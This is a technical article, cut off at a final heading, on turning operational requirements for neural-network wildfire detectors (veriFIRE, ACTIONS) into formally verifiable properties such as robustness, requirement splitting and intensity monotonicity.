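# Writing formal specifications for a learned perception system: from an operational requirement to properties a verifier can check

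## What a neural network verifier checks, and the wildfire detector used as the main example

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what software does. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precise claim about it, and tries either to prove the claim for every input in a given set or to find an input that breaks it. The person writing the claim usually starts from an operational requirement, which is what a user needs from the whole system in service (for instance, "report 95% of fires"). They must turn this requirement into properties, which are mathematical statements about the network's outputs over a defined set of inputs. The properties, their input sets and the assumptions behind them make up the specification.

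Writing the specification can be easy for an ordinary program. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) opens with Alan Turing's 1949 hand proof that a short routine computes the factorial of its input. Turing could compare the routine against the definition of the factorial, but a wildfire detector has no such definition. Most of the difficulty of specifying one comes from this lack.

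The main example is veriFIRE, a joint project of the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The project applies verification to Elbit's airborne wildfire detector, which is built around two neural networks.

### From pixels to a score

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and adds a constant. Most units then apply a simple non-linear step. The most common one in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input x and computes max(0, 2x + 1), so x = 3 gives 7 and x = −2 gives 0. Larger networks arrange such units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Networks for images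 mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights to every patch of the picture. These layers still compute weighted sums, with many of the weights set to zero.

The weights determine which function a network computes, and they can be hard to interpret even in a tiny network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two networks with the same shape: two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and returns the larger of its two inputs, which a few lines of algebra prove. The second has weights like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, the kind that training produces. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but this isn't apparent from the weights.

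A fire detector takes pixel values as input and outputs a single number, the score. The system raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold τ. Every step from pixels to score is explicit arithmetic, so a program can analyze it even if a person can't interpret the weights.

### What a query asks

A query puts one question to a verifier. It consists of the network, a constraint on the inputs and a constraint on the outputs. If f is the network, X the set of allowed inputs and ψ the condition that the output should meet, then the property is:

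for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

X usually contains infinitely many points, so no program can try them one by one. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers therefore search for a violation instead:

is there an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails?

A set of constraints is satisfiable (SAT) if some choice of values meets all of them, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if no choice does. The constraints here describe a violation of the property, so a result of UNSAT means that no violation exists and the verifier has proved the property. SAT means that the verifier has refuted the property, and it returns the input that violates it as a counterexample.

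For example, a network with a single unit might compute y = ReLU(2x − 1), with x ranging over [0, 1]. The weighted sum 2x − 1 then ranges from −1 to 1, and the ReLU sets negative values to 0, so y ranges from 0 to 1.

- Property: y is at most 1. The query asks for an x in [0, 1] with y > 1. That would need 2x − 1 > 1, so x > 1, which the input constraint forbids. The result is UNSAT, and the property holds.
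- Property: y is at most 0.5. The query asks for an x in [0, 1] with y > 0.5. Any x above 0.75 will do, and x = 1 gives y = 1. The result is SAT, with x = 1 as a counterexample.

The reversal is easy to get wrong. Someone who submits "y ≤ 1" as the output constraint, where the verifier needs "y > 1", gets SAT back (x = 0 satisfies it) and may conclude that a true property is false. Under the rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, every specification defines a counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claim of SAT only if the tool supplies a counterexample that they can confirm by running the network on it. Anyone can quickly repeat that check. A claim of UNSAT has no single input to test, so accepting it means trusting the verifier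 or a separate check of its proof.

The third possible outcome is undecided, which usually means that the verifier ran out of time. A ReLU unit has two modes, off and on, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Checking robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and verifiers that guarantee an answer can take exponential time. Most tools avoid going through every combination by computing bounds on the output, but these bounds can be too loose to show whether the property holds.

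Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of such looseness. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. A method that passes only intervals from one layer to the next computes that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2. It doesn't track their dependence on the same inputs, so it puts z between −4 and 4 and cannot confirm a true property such as z ≤ 3. Splitting the range of x₂ at zero and repeating the calculation gives an upper bound of exactly 3 on each half, which proves the property. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits the problem, recomputes the bounds on the pieces, and repeats until every piece is resolved or time runs out. α,β-CROWN, which took first place at VNN-COMP 2025, combines branch and bound with a sharper method that would have found z = 2x₁ directly. The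 veriFIRE team also uses α,β-CROWN.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the standard terms for the difference. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A verifier that uses only interval bounds is sound but incomplete. Even soundness is conditional, because most tools state specifications in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes this mismatch.

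### Proof and testing

A test checks the network's output for one input, while a proof covers every input in the set. Bollig's second network seems to approximate the maximum of its inputs in the three outputs listed above, but it fails when both inputs are −10. All three ReLU units then give 0, so the network returns 0.07, the constant in its last layer, instead of −10. A tester who tried only positive inputs would miss this error. A verifier whose input set included negative numbers would have to account for them before it could report a proof.

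The person who writes the specification has to judge whether the failure matters, because a verifier cannot determine what the inputs represent. If the two inputs are distances, negative values never occur and the input set should exclude them. If they are temperatures in Celsius, negative values can occur and the failure is a fault in the network.

Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible images. The veriFIRE detector takes 1,250 pixel values at a time, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be more than 10³⁷⁶ possible inputs. Nearly all of those would be noise that no sensor will ever record, so proving a property for all of them would be wasted effort even if a tool could do it. The goal is to find a small set of inputs that still contains the cases that matter.

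Testing remains useful alongside proof. Running the detector on a representative sample of recorded fires gives an estimate of how often it finds them, which is what a requirement like "95% of fires" specifies. A proof rules out every violation within the stated set of inputs, but it doesn't give a frequency or cover anything outside that set.

### Local robustness, the property most studied

Most verification research has concentrated on one property. Local robustness says that small changes to one given input do not change the network's decision. For a reference image x₀ and a limit ε:

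for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the decision on x equals the decision on x₀.

The double bars denote the distance between two images, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.1, every pixel can become brighter or darker by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Albarghouthi's example is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 7, which a classifier should still label as a 7 after a slight change in brightness. For a fire detector that raises an alert on x₀, the query would limit each pixel to a small interval around its value in x₀, and the verifier would search within those intervals for an image that scores below τ. UNSAT would mean that no change within those intervals can prevent the alert.

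Anyone can write a local robustness property without knowing what the images show, because it needs only an image, a number ε and the network. Alberti and colleagues say this is why local robustness dominates: with inputs such as images or text, describing what the network should compute is often impractical or impossible, but local robustness still makes sense.

Local robustness is also a modest property. The form above compares the network's output with its own decision on x₀, so a detector passes if it misses a fire and keeps missing it under every small disturbance. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's version prevents this by requiring the correct class for x₀, one labelled image at a time. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that local robustness also cannot express relations between several runs of a network. This limit matters more for wildfires,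 because "a stronger fire never gets a lower score than a weaker one" is such a relation.

### The veriFIRE detector

The system flies on an aircraft and uses infrared sensors, which record heat radiation as a sequence of image frames. The first network scans the frames and proposes suspicious regions. For each region, the second network receives a 25 × 25 pixel crop from each of two consecutive frames, which are the 1,250 numbers mentioned above, and returns a score. If the score reaches τ, the system raises an alert.

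The second network is small enough for current verifiers to attempt. It has 92,481 parameters, with three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input.

The detector can raise a false alarm, when the score reaches τ but the crop contains no fire, or miss a fire, when the crop contains one but the score stays below τ. Raising τ removes false alarms but causes more missed fires, and lowering it does the opposite. The developers set τ to suit the client, since the right balance depends on how serious each kind of error is for them.

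A proof about the second network covers only fires for which the first network has proposed a region. If the first network misses a fire, the second never receives the crop, and the fire goes unreported regardless of any proof about the second network's scores.

### Why nobody can write down the right answers

Training on example images set the second network's parameters. No document gives the correct score for a new crop, and nobody could write one that covers every possible crop. Bollig similarly points out that, for an animal classifier, it is extremely hard to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network.

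The inputs to some networks have a plain meaning. Albarghouthi describes a network that helps an aircraft avoid collisions, using inputs such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each. It scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the network's own aircraft flies fast. An aviation expert can read that property, dispute it and correct it. But Albarghouthi warns that experts may still miss corner cases, and he is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification.

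The obvious property for the wildfire detector is that if a crop contains a fire, the score reaches τ, but the expert cannot write the "if" part in a form a verifier can use. "At least 55,947 feet away" is a constraint on one input, whereas nobody knows how to write "this crop contains a fire" as a constraint on 1,250 pixel values. A verifier can still check partial properties, which start from images whose content is already known and state how the score should respond to a change that people understand. The project's first paper, *veriFIRE* (2022), considers the property that if the detector classifies a fire correctly, it should continue to do so as that fire grows more intense.

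## From the operational requirement to requirements on the network

A user states what a whole system must do, but a verifier examines one network, so someone has to work out which part of the user's requirement the network is responsible for and restate it in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers at the University of York and the Glasgow company Craft Prospect published a detailed account of this step for ACTIONS, a project to detect wildfires from small satellites.

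The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements* lists the requirements and gives a reason for each. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes the system they apply to. Eight satellites would photograph the ground, and each would run a neural network on board that labels every pixel as fire or not fire. The satellite would then send a short text alert with the fire's position to a ground station. The researchers planned to deploy the system first over Oregon.

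They identified two hazards: the emergency services could miss a fire, or they could go to a fire that doesn't exist. They used these to derive four requirements on the system and then four on the network, labelled MLSR1 to MLSR4.

| Requirement on the system | Requirement on the network |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m of its true position | MLSR1: every pixel labelled as fire lies less than 6 pixels outside the real fire's boundary |
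| Alert the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures in the area | MLSR2: identify the presence of a fire that meets the "Schroeder conditions", for 95% of real fires |
| Raise false alarms no more often than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | MLSR3: report a fire in a frame without one at most 52 times a month |
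| None | MLSR4: meet the performance requirements across a table of land types, fire sizes and other conditions |

None of the system requirements mentions machine learning, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the same requirements would apply equally to a conventional detector. The three-hour limit remains a requirement on the whole system because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how quickly the alert reaches the ground. The network must process each frame within five seconds to keep up with the satellite's movement, but five seconds is a tiny part of three hours.

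### What each translation changes

MLSR1 replaces the system's 200 m limit with a limit of 6 pixels. At 30 m per pixel, the resolution of the training images, 6 pixels is 180 m. That leaves 20 m for errors elsewhere, such as in matching the image to the map, which the project assumes is correct. The conversion holds only at this resolution. Hawkins and colleagues list the satellite's own instrument at up to 10 m per pixel. At that resolution 6 pixels would be 60 m, so the network could violate MLSR1 while the system still met its 200 m limit. With 40 m pixels, 6 pixels would be 240 m, and the network could satisfy MLSR1 while the system exceeded its limit. It would be safer to keep the limit in metres and list the pixel size as an assumption.

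MLSR1 also restricts only how far the labelled area extends beyond the fire, so a network that never labels a pixel as fire meets it. MLSR2 rules that network out, so neither requirement is much use without the other.

MLSR2 changes what counts as a fire. The Schroeder conditions are published threshold tests that label active fires in images from the Landsat-8 satellite. A computer can apply them to thousands of images, but the network must now match the labels this rule produces. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the rule may label intense heat in towns as fire. A network that correctly ignored a hot industrial site would then be counted as missing a fire. The rule also uses seven of the image's spectral bands (ranges of wavelength) and some additional data, while the network receives only three bands. Two pixels could be identical in those three bands but have different labels, and no network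 could match both.

The unit of counting also changes, because the system requirement counts fires while MLSR2 concerns the presence of a fire in a frame. If a frame contains two fires and the network detects only one, it has arguably met MLSR2, even though the fire service has not been alerted to the other.

The limit in MLSR3 comes from FIRMS, NASA's fire information service. In an average month, FIRMS makes about 5,000 wildfire detections in the United States, of which about 52 are false. The project applied the national figure of 52 to Oregon alone. If Oregon had 200 detections in a month, the same error rate would allow about two false alarms. A fire service might still accept 52, but that is a much weaker standard than matching FIRMS's error rate within Oregon.

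Testing a network against a monthly limit on false alarms requires knowing how many images it will process each month. If the satellites took 10,000 fire-free frames a month, the limit would be one false alarm in about 190 frames. The network works on tiles of 48 × 48 pixels, and a frame holds roughly 1,400 of them, so it could raise a false alarm on only about one tile in 270,000. Doubling the number of satellites would halve the allowed false-alarm rate, even for the same network.

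The table behind MLSR4 lists the conditions the network must handle and those it need not. It excludes deserts, the sea, night, fires too weak to meet the Schroeder conditions and fires smaller than 30 × 30 m, the area of one Landsat-8 pixel. The size exclusion affects the three-hour limit, which runs from when the fire starts, because every fire starts small. A fire that takes two hours to reach 30 × 30 m leaves the system one hour to detect it and deliver the alert. Because night is also excluded, a fire that starts after the last daylight pass would go unreported until morning, well over three hours later. The University of York guidance covers this case by limiting alerts to "visible" fires, a word missing from the system requirements in the 2023 paper.

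The table also doesn't clearly cover some fires. A fire at ten in the morning falls in none of its three daytime periods, and a fire front 20 m wide and 300 m long has no obvious size class. A fire service that reads "identifies 95% of fires" would need to know about all of these limits, because it will have to find the excluded fires some other way.

### A 95% network in a longer chain

MLSR2 gives the network the same 95% target as the whole system, although Hawkins and colleagues say that the network is only partly responsible for meeting it. Other parts of the system can lose fires too. Suppose that the network finds exactly 95% of fires and that the links after it deliver 99% of the resulting alerts. The fire service then hears about

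0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405,

or 94.05% of fires, and the system fails its requirement even though the network meets its own. To reach 95% overall, the network would have to find 0.95 / 0.99, or about 96%. Each further link that can lose an alert raises this figure.

The same calculation applies to the veriFIRE detector, whose first network proposes regions for the second to score. If the first network proposed a region for 98% of fires, the second would have to detect 0.95 / 0.98, or about 96.9%, of the fires it received. Those fires may be easier or harder to detect than the average fire, so whoever measures the second network's rate should use crops that the first network proposed.

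### Showing 95% under every condition

MLSR4 leaves open whether the network must reach 95% on average across the listed conditions or within each of them. Suppose 8% of fires burn under heavy cloud, and the network finds half of those and 99% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.50, or 95.1%, so it meets the requirement on average but not under heavy cloud.

The strictest reading requires 95% in every combination of conditions. The table has five land types in scope, three fire sizes, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons, which makes

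5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,800 combinations.

Each combination needs enough test fires to rule out luck. If the network's true detection rate in one of them were 95% or lower, its chance of finding n fires in a row would be at most 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is about 4.85%. So 59 fires without a miss are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 95%. For all the combinations together, that comes to

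1,800 × 59 = 106,200 fires.

At 5,000 wildfires a month, FIRMS would need 21 months to detect that many across the whole United States, and real fires would not be spread evenly across the combinations in the table. The figure also assumes that the network misses no fires. A network that finds 99% of fires has only a 55% chance of finding 59 in a row, so it would fail in hundreds of combinations by chance. Allowing one miss per combination raises the number of fires needed to 93 for each, or 167,400 in total.

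Other readings of MLSR4 require far fewer test fires. The table has 22 in-scope values (such as "urban" or "winter"), and testing each value separately takes at most 22 × 59 = 1,298 fires. Testing only the average takes 59. Hawkins and colleagues require the data to cover the combinations but set no minimum number of images for each. Someone has to choose between these readings before collecting test data, because the choice changes the number of fires needed by a factor of more than a thousand.

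A verifier can't take over this work, because land type and cloud cover, like fire itself, have no definition in pixel values.

### Requirements in structured English

Several of these ambiguities come from ordinary English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) reduces them by accepting only sentences with a fixed structure, which it translates into logical formulas. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues extended FRET to accept requirements that include probabilities, and tried it on an aircraft perception system from the aerospace group RTX. The system combines conventional sensors with neural networks to support automatic taxiing, take-off and landing.

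RTX supplied 21 requirements, 19 of them probabilistic, and FRET could express them all. Agreeing on what the requirements meant took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, with partners who already knew formal logic.

Requirement P-006 concerns runway incursions, when something is on the runway that shouldn't be there. In automatic take-off mode, whenever an incursion occurs, the system must detect it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. FRET has separate fields for the mode, condition, component, probability, timing and response, and the writer has to make choices that English would leave vague. "Whenever" makes the requirement apply at every time step during the incursion, while "upon" makes it apply only when the incursion begins. The writer of a wildfire requirement must also decide whether the detector has to find a fire in every frame that shows it or only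 once.

The position of the probability also matters. Mavridou and colleagues considered putting it at the start of the requirement, where it would cover the whole statement "if there is an incursion, the system detects it". This statement is true whenever there is no incursion, so if incursions occurred on 0.5% of flights, a system that never detected any would satisfy it on 99.5% of flights. They therefore put the probability after the condition, so that it covers only the detection. A fire requirement such as "correct on 95% of frames" has the same weakness as the version they rejected, since a detector that never raises an alert is correct on every frame without a fire.

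A fixed structure doesn't guarantee that the formula has the right content. In P-012, which also concerns runway incursions, the English text gives the required probability as "greater than 0.99%", while the formula has 0.9999. Read literally, 0.99% would let the system miss about 9,900 incursions in 10,000. If the writer meant 0.99, the system could miss 100, and under the formula it could miss one. A neighbouring requirement has 99.99% in its text and 0.9999 in its formula, so the error in P-012 is probably in the text. A verifier couldn't detect it, because all three numbers give valid formulas.

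Experts can also get the translation itself wrong. An early version of the extended FRET produced formulas that imposed no constraint if a flight mode never ended. Mavridou and colleagues found the error only because they had built a separate program to check the formulas against randomly generated models.

Even a correct formula can leave its terms undefined. Another RTX requirement is that the system shall be accurate under ideal conditions. In the formula, "accurate" means that the estimate exactly equals the true value, which a measured distance almost never does, and "ideal conditions" is a true-or-false variable. FRET doesn't define which camera images count as ideal. RTX could still use the formulas because it checked them against a probabilistic model of the whole system, in which such variables already have values. A neural network verifier would need the variables defined as constraints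 on pixels.

### Drafting requirements with language models

Formalisation takes experts a lot of time, so several groups have had language models write the first draft. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reviewed 35 papers and found that models write short assertions about one point in a program more reliably than complete specifications. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) paired a model with a program verifier and tested the combination on nine Lockheed Martin systems. It reached 46.5% verification accuracy, comparable to an established NASA tool, but the model sometimes misinterpreted the requirements.

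Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, show where such errors arise. They wrote out 71 requirements by hand from three descriptions of robots working with people, and compared a model's output with this reference at each stage:

- Extracting requirements from the text: the model missed 28 of the 71.
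- Deciding which requirements a verification tool could handle: it was right on 63 of the 71.
- Translating requirements into queries: 69 of 72 were valid in form, but only 25 matched the reference exactly. A language model acting as judge accepted another 31 as equivalent, for a total of 77.8%.

More than half of the accepted translations therefore depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers also gave the later stages correct input from the reference, so these figures exclude the errors that would build up if the stages ran in sequence.

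Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, instead checked 450 formulas by hand. Six models had each made five attempts at each of 15 requirements. They conclude that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for a process that people still supervise.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes that the model should list several readings of a requirement instead of choosing one. Software would then show the engineer concrete scenarios in which the readings differ, and the engineer would reject the wrong ones. The paper reports no measurements, but the idea would suit MLSR4, where the main difficulty is noticing that the requirement has several readings.

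Models newer than the ones in these experiments probably write better formulas. That helps less with a fire detector, because none of the experiments required a model to define the content of an image in pixel values. A better model also cannot find in the text a decision that nobody has made, such as whether 95% applies to each level of cloud.

### Sorting the requirements

Once the requirements are precise enough, three questions, asked in this order, show how to check each one.

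1. Could the requirement fail even if the network gave the right output for every image? If so, it belongs to the whole system, and the engineers have to split off the network's share, as ACTIONS did.
2. Does it state a rate or a probability over the cases that occur in service? If so, it needs statistics from a representative sample.
3. Does it cover every input in a set, and can someone write both the set and the required output as constraints on numbers? If so, a verifier can try to prove it.

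The last question reflects what verifiers accept as input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that VNN-LIB, the usual language for queries, describes logical conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Its first version also assumes a single network, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026). Such a query cannot describe orbits, radio links or the share of fires that burn under cloud.

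| Requirement | How to check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert within 3 hours | Analysis and tests of the whole system | Depends on orbits and communication links |
| MLSR2, 95% of fires | Statistics | States a share of real fires |
| MLSR3, 52 false alarms a month | Statistics | States a rate, and also needs the number of frames a month |
| MLSR4, all listed conditions | Statistics for each condition or combination | The conditions have no definition in pixels |
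| MLSR1, within 6 pixels | Tests on labelled images | Covers "all points", but the true boundary comes from a label |
| On one recorded background, a detected fire stays detected as its signal grows stronger | Verifier | Both the images and the required score can be constraints |

A requirement that says "all", as MLSR1 does, isn't necessarily provable. For one labelled image, a verifier could try to prove that small pixel changes never push the network's output more than 6 pixels past the labelled boundary. It couldn't do this for every image of a fire, because nobody can write down that set.

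For the same reason, "whenever an image contains a fire, the detector raises an alert" passes the first two questions but fails the third.

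## Choosing a property to stand in for "detects every wildfire"

As a formula, "raise an alert whenever an image contains a fire" would read:

for every crop x, if Fire(x), then f(x) ≥ τ.

Here Fire(x) stands for the missing definition, a formula that is true for exactly the crops that show a fire. The 2022 *veriFIRE* paper says the team would ideally prove that the network identifies "any possible wildfire within any possible image", but that this is difficult to formulate rigorously.

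### Why nobody can write Fire(x)

If someone did write the formula, a program could evaluate it on each crop and raise an alert whenever it was true, and Elbit would have little reason to train a network. The specification therefore has to start from the same function that the network was trained to supply.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the car industry's software safety standard to learned components, turns this argument into a rule. If engineers can specify a requirement completely, they should program it instead of using machine learning. This rules out machine learning for "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which suitable sensors and signal processing can handle, but not for "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian.

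A possible exception is a formula that needs data the aircraft doesn't carry, because a network that approximated it would be useful. The Schroeder conditions, which label fires in the satellite project, are close to this case. But a proof that used them as the specification would show only that the network agrees with them, including where they are wrong.

Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help either. The 2018 report describes a standing pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. This can be written as a logical formula, but someone then has to define "leg" in pixels, which the report calls the grounding problem. Describing a new wildfire as "a small hot spot that has just appeared against a cooler background" has the same problem, and a vehicle with a hot engine might also fit the description.

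One way to avoid describing the images is to let every pixel take any value in its range, but according to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), this makes useful results on deep perception networks difficult to obtain. For a fire detector, the set of allowed images would include crops with and without fires, so no single required score could be right for all of them.

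According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the more common option is to define the set of realistic inputs as the union of small regions around each training image. These regions can exclude nearly all the inputs the network will receive. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports that, for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, they contained 0% of the test images. The paper instead groups images by which of the network's units they activate, which covered up to 84% of the test images. But this method uses the network under test to define the input set, so if the network wrongly groups a faint fire with empty backgrounds, the specification could contain the same mistake.

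The remaining option is a partial specification, a statement that should hold for any good detector but doesn't define one. The 2018 report suggests looking for changes to the input whose effect on the output is known. For example, moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right should leave the answer unchanged. Local robustness is the same kind of property, but for small changes to pixel values. When a fire grows stronger, we know only that the score shouldn't go down.

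### What the clients asked for

The veriFIRE team found that local robustness, the usual choice, was of limited interest to the system's potential clients. According to the 2022 *veriFIRE* paper, clients may want a guarantee that some features of the detector's performance are not random, for example that if the platform detects a small wildfire in a given scenario, it will also detect a stronger one.

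The paper doesn't explain why the clients weren't interested, but some arithmetic shows why local robustness cannot give them this guarantee. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a fire adds 0.3 to its brightest pixel. Doubling the fire's intensity adds another 0.3 there, so a robustness query with ε = 0.1 covers the fire only up to about 1.33 times its original strength. The query also covers every other way of changing 1,250 pixels by up to 0.1 each, hardly any of which look like a growing fire.

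Raising ε to 0.3 would include the doubled fire, but it would also let the verifier subtract 0.3 from the brightest pixel and matching amounts from the others, which removes the fire. The property would then require an alert on an empty background. Any ε large enough to include the doubled fire also includes the empty background, because the original image is equally far from both.

The clients' request needs a set of images in which only the strength of the fire changes. Elbit's simulator already produced such images for training. It takes a background crop b, made of two consecutive frames without a fire, and plants a target pattern t (the normalised image of a fire signal) in the second frame:

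x(α; b, t) = (b⁽¹⁾, b⁽²⁾ + α·t).

The intensity factor α is 1 for the baseline fire and 2 for a fire twice as strong. Adding the images in this way is a good approximation for an early fire, which is smaller than one pixel.

### From consistency to detection preservation

The 2022 paper defines two properties on these images. With the notation above, a network has local consistency for one pattern t and one background b if

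for every α₁ ≥ α₂, f(x(α₁; b, t)) ≥ f(x(α₂; b, t)).

It has global consistency if this holds for every pattern t in a set S and every background b in a set B. If S and B are finite collections of recordings, global consistency is a long list of local checks. The paper also allows S and B to represent all possible fire signals and all possible backgrounds. Someone would then have to define the set of all backgrounds without a fire, which is as hard as defining Fire(x).

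The formula for local consistency also puts no limits on α. Read literally, it covers negative intensities and fires brighter than any sensor could record. The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper restricts α to a range from 1 to α_max, which gives full monotonicity:

for all α₁, α₂ in [1, α_max] with α₁ ≥ α₂, f(x(α₁; b, t)) ≥ f(x(α₂; b, t)).

The team didn't verify this property. It verified a weaker one, anchored monotonicity, which compares each stronger fire only with the baseline:

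for every α in [1, α_max], f(x(α; b, t)) ≥ f(x(1; b, t)).

Anchored monotonicity is easier to check than full monotonicity because its baseline score is a fixed number that the team can compute in advance. Full monotonicity has two unknown intensities and requires comparing two runs of the network. The 2026 paper calls the anchored property "local intensity consistency", but the 2022 paper uses "local consistency" for the full version.

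Neither formula mentions τ, although the clients' request was about alerts. Detection preservation puts the threshold back:

if f(x(1; b, t)) ≥ τ, then f(x(α; b, t)) ≥ τ for every α in [1, α_max].

The 2022 paper explains local consistency as meaning that if the network finds a wildfire in an image, it will also find one when the signal is stronger. The paper's formula is stricter, because it forbids any drop in the score, even one that leaves the score far above the threshold.

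For a given background, pattern and range, the three properties form a chain.

- Full monotonicity implies anchored monotonicity. Set α₂ = 1 in the full version. Every α₁ in the range is at least 1, so f(x(α₁; b, t)) ≥ f(x(1; b, t)), which is the anchored version.
- Anchored monotonicity implies detection preservation. Suppose the baseline fire is detected, so f(x(1; b, t)) ≥ τ. For every α in the range, anchored monotonicity gives f(x(α; b, t)) ≥ f(x(1; b, t)) ≥ τ, so the stronger fire is detected too.

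### Four score curves

Neither implication holds in reverse, as some invented score curves show. Each curve gives the score for one fire on one background as α increases from 1 to 2, with τ = 0.5.

| Curve | Score as the fire doubles in strength | Full monotonicity | Anchored monotonicity | Detection preservation | Alert raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0.60 to 0.90, then falls to 0.70 | Fails | Holds | Holds | At every intensity |
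| B | Falls from 0.90 to 0.85 | Fails | Fails | Holds | At every intensity |
| C | Rises from 0.40 to 0.45 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Never |
| D | Falls from 0.60 to 0.45 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Only for weaker fires |

Curve A breaks full monotonicity on its way down from 0.90, but it never drops below its starting score of 0.60.

Curve B breaks anchored monotonicity without missing a fire, because its lowest score is 0.35 above the threshold τ. A verifier would report a counterexample for B just as it would for D, where the detector does miss the fire. If D falls at a steady rate, it crosses the threshold at α ≈ 1.67, and the detector misses every stronger fire. The veriFIRE team found counterexamples to anchored monotonicity for 877 of its 2,011 background-target pairs, but counting the missed fires among them requires comparing the scores with τ.

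Curve C satisfies all three properties but never raises an alert. Monotonicity constrains only how scores compare with each other, so it can hold however low the scores are. Detection preservation holds because it applies only when the baseline fire is detected, and curve C doesn't detect it.

That "if" also means that detection preservation doesn't guarantee what the clients wanted. Suppose the score rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.45 as the fire gets stronger. Detection preservation holds because the detector misses the baseline fire, and anchored monotonicity holds because the score never drops below 0.40. Yet the detector finds a medium fire and misses a stronger one, which the clients wanted to rule out. Full monotonicity would rule this out, and so would a version of detection preservation that starts from every intensity instead of only the baseline, but that again means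 comparing two runs of the network. A remedy that takes less computation is to choose a baseline fire strong enough for the detector to find and make no claim about weaker fires.

### A case like curve D in particle physics

At CERN's LHCb experiment, training produced a fault similar to curve D's in a classifier that decides in real time which particle collisions to keep. The classifier looks for heavy particles that travel a measurable distance before they decay, so the physicists want a candidate's score to rise with that distance. In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) found that an ordinary network learned to reject candidates with the largest distances. Few heavy particles live that long, and at such distances the training data contained more background events than real ones. Rejecting all candidates at those distances gave the best overall detection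 rate on the training sample, so average performance would not have revealed the problem. A fire detector could likewise learn to reject very bright spots if most of those in its training data were not fires.

Kitouni and colleagues fixed the fault by building monotonicity into the network. They train a network g whose output changes by at most λ when any one input changes by 1, and then add λ times each input that should push the score up:

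f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of those inputs).

The slope of g with respect to any of these inputs is at least −λ, and the added term adds λ, so the total slope is never negative. LHCb now uses this design to select data arriving at about 40 terabits per second, according to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023).

If the same design were applied to every pixel of the second frame, a wildfire detector would be fully monotonic on every background for any fire that only adds brightness, and no verifier would be needed for that property. But the detector would probably raise more false alarms. Its score could never fall when the surroundings became brighter, so it could not learn that a hot spot matters less on a sun-warmed hillside. The veriFIRE detector is also a convolutional network, and Kitouni and colleagues note that the weight-scaling method that tended to train best would not work in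 such networks. Checking monotonicity only along the line from a weak fire to a strong one still lets the network use contrast.

### Blur tolerance

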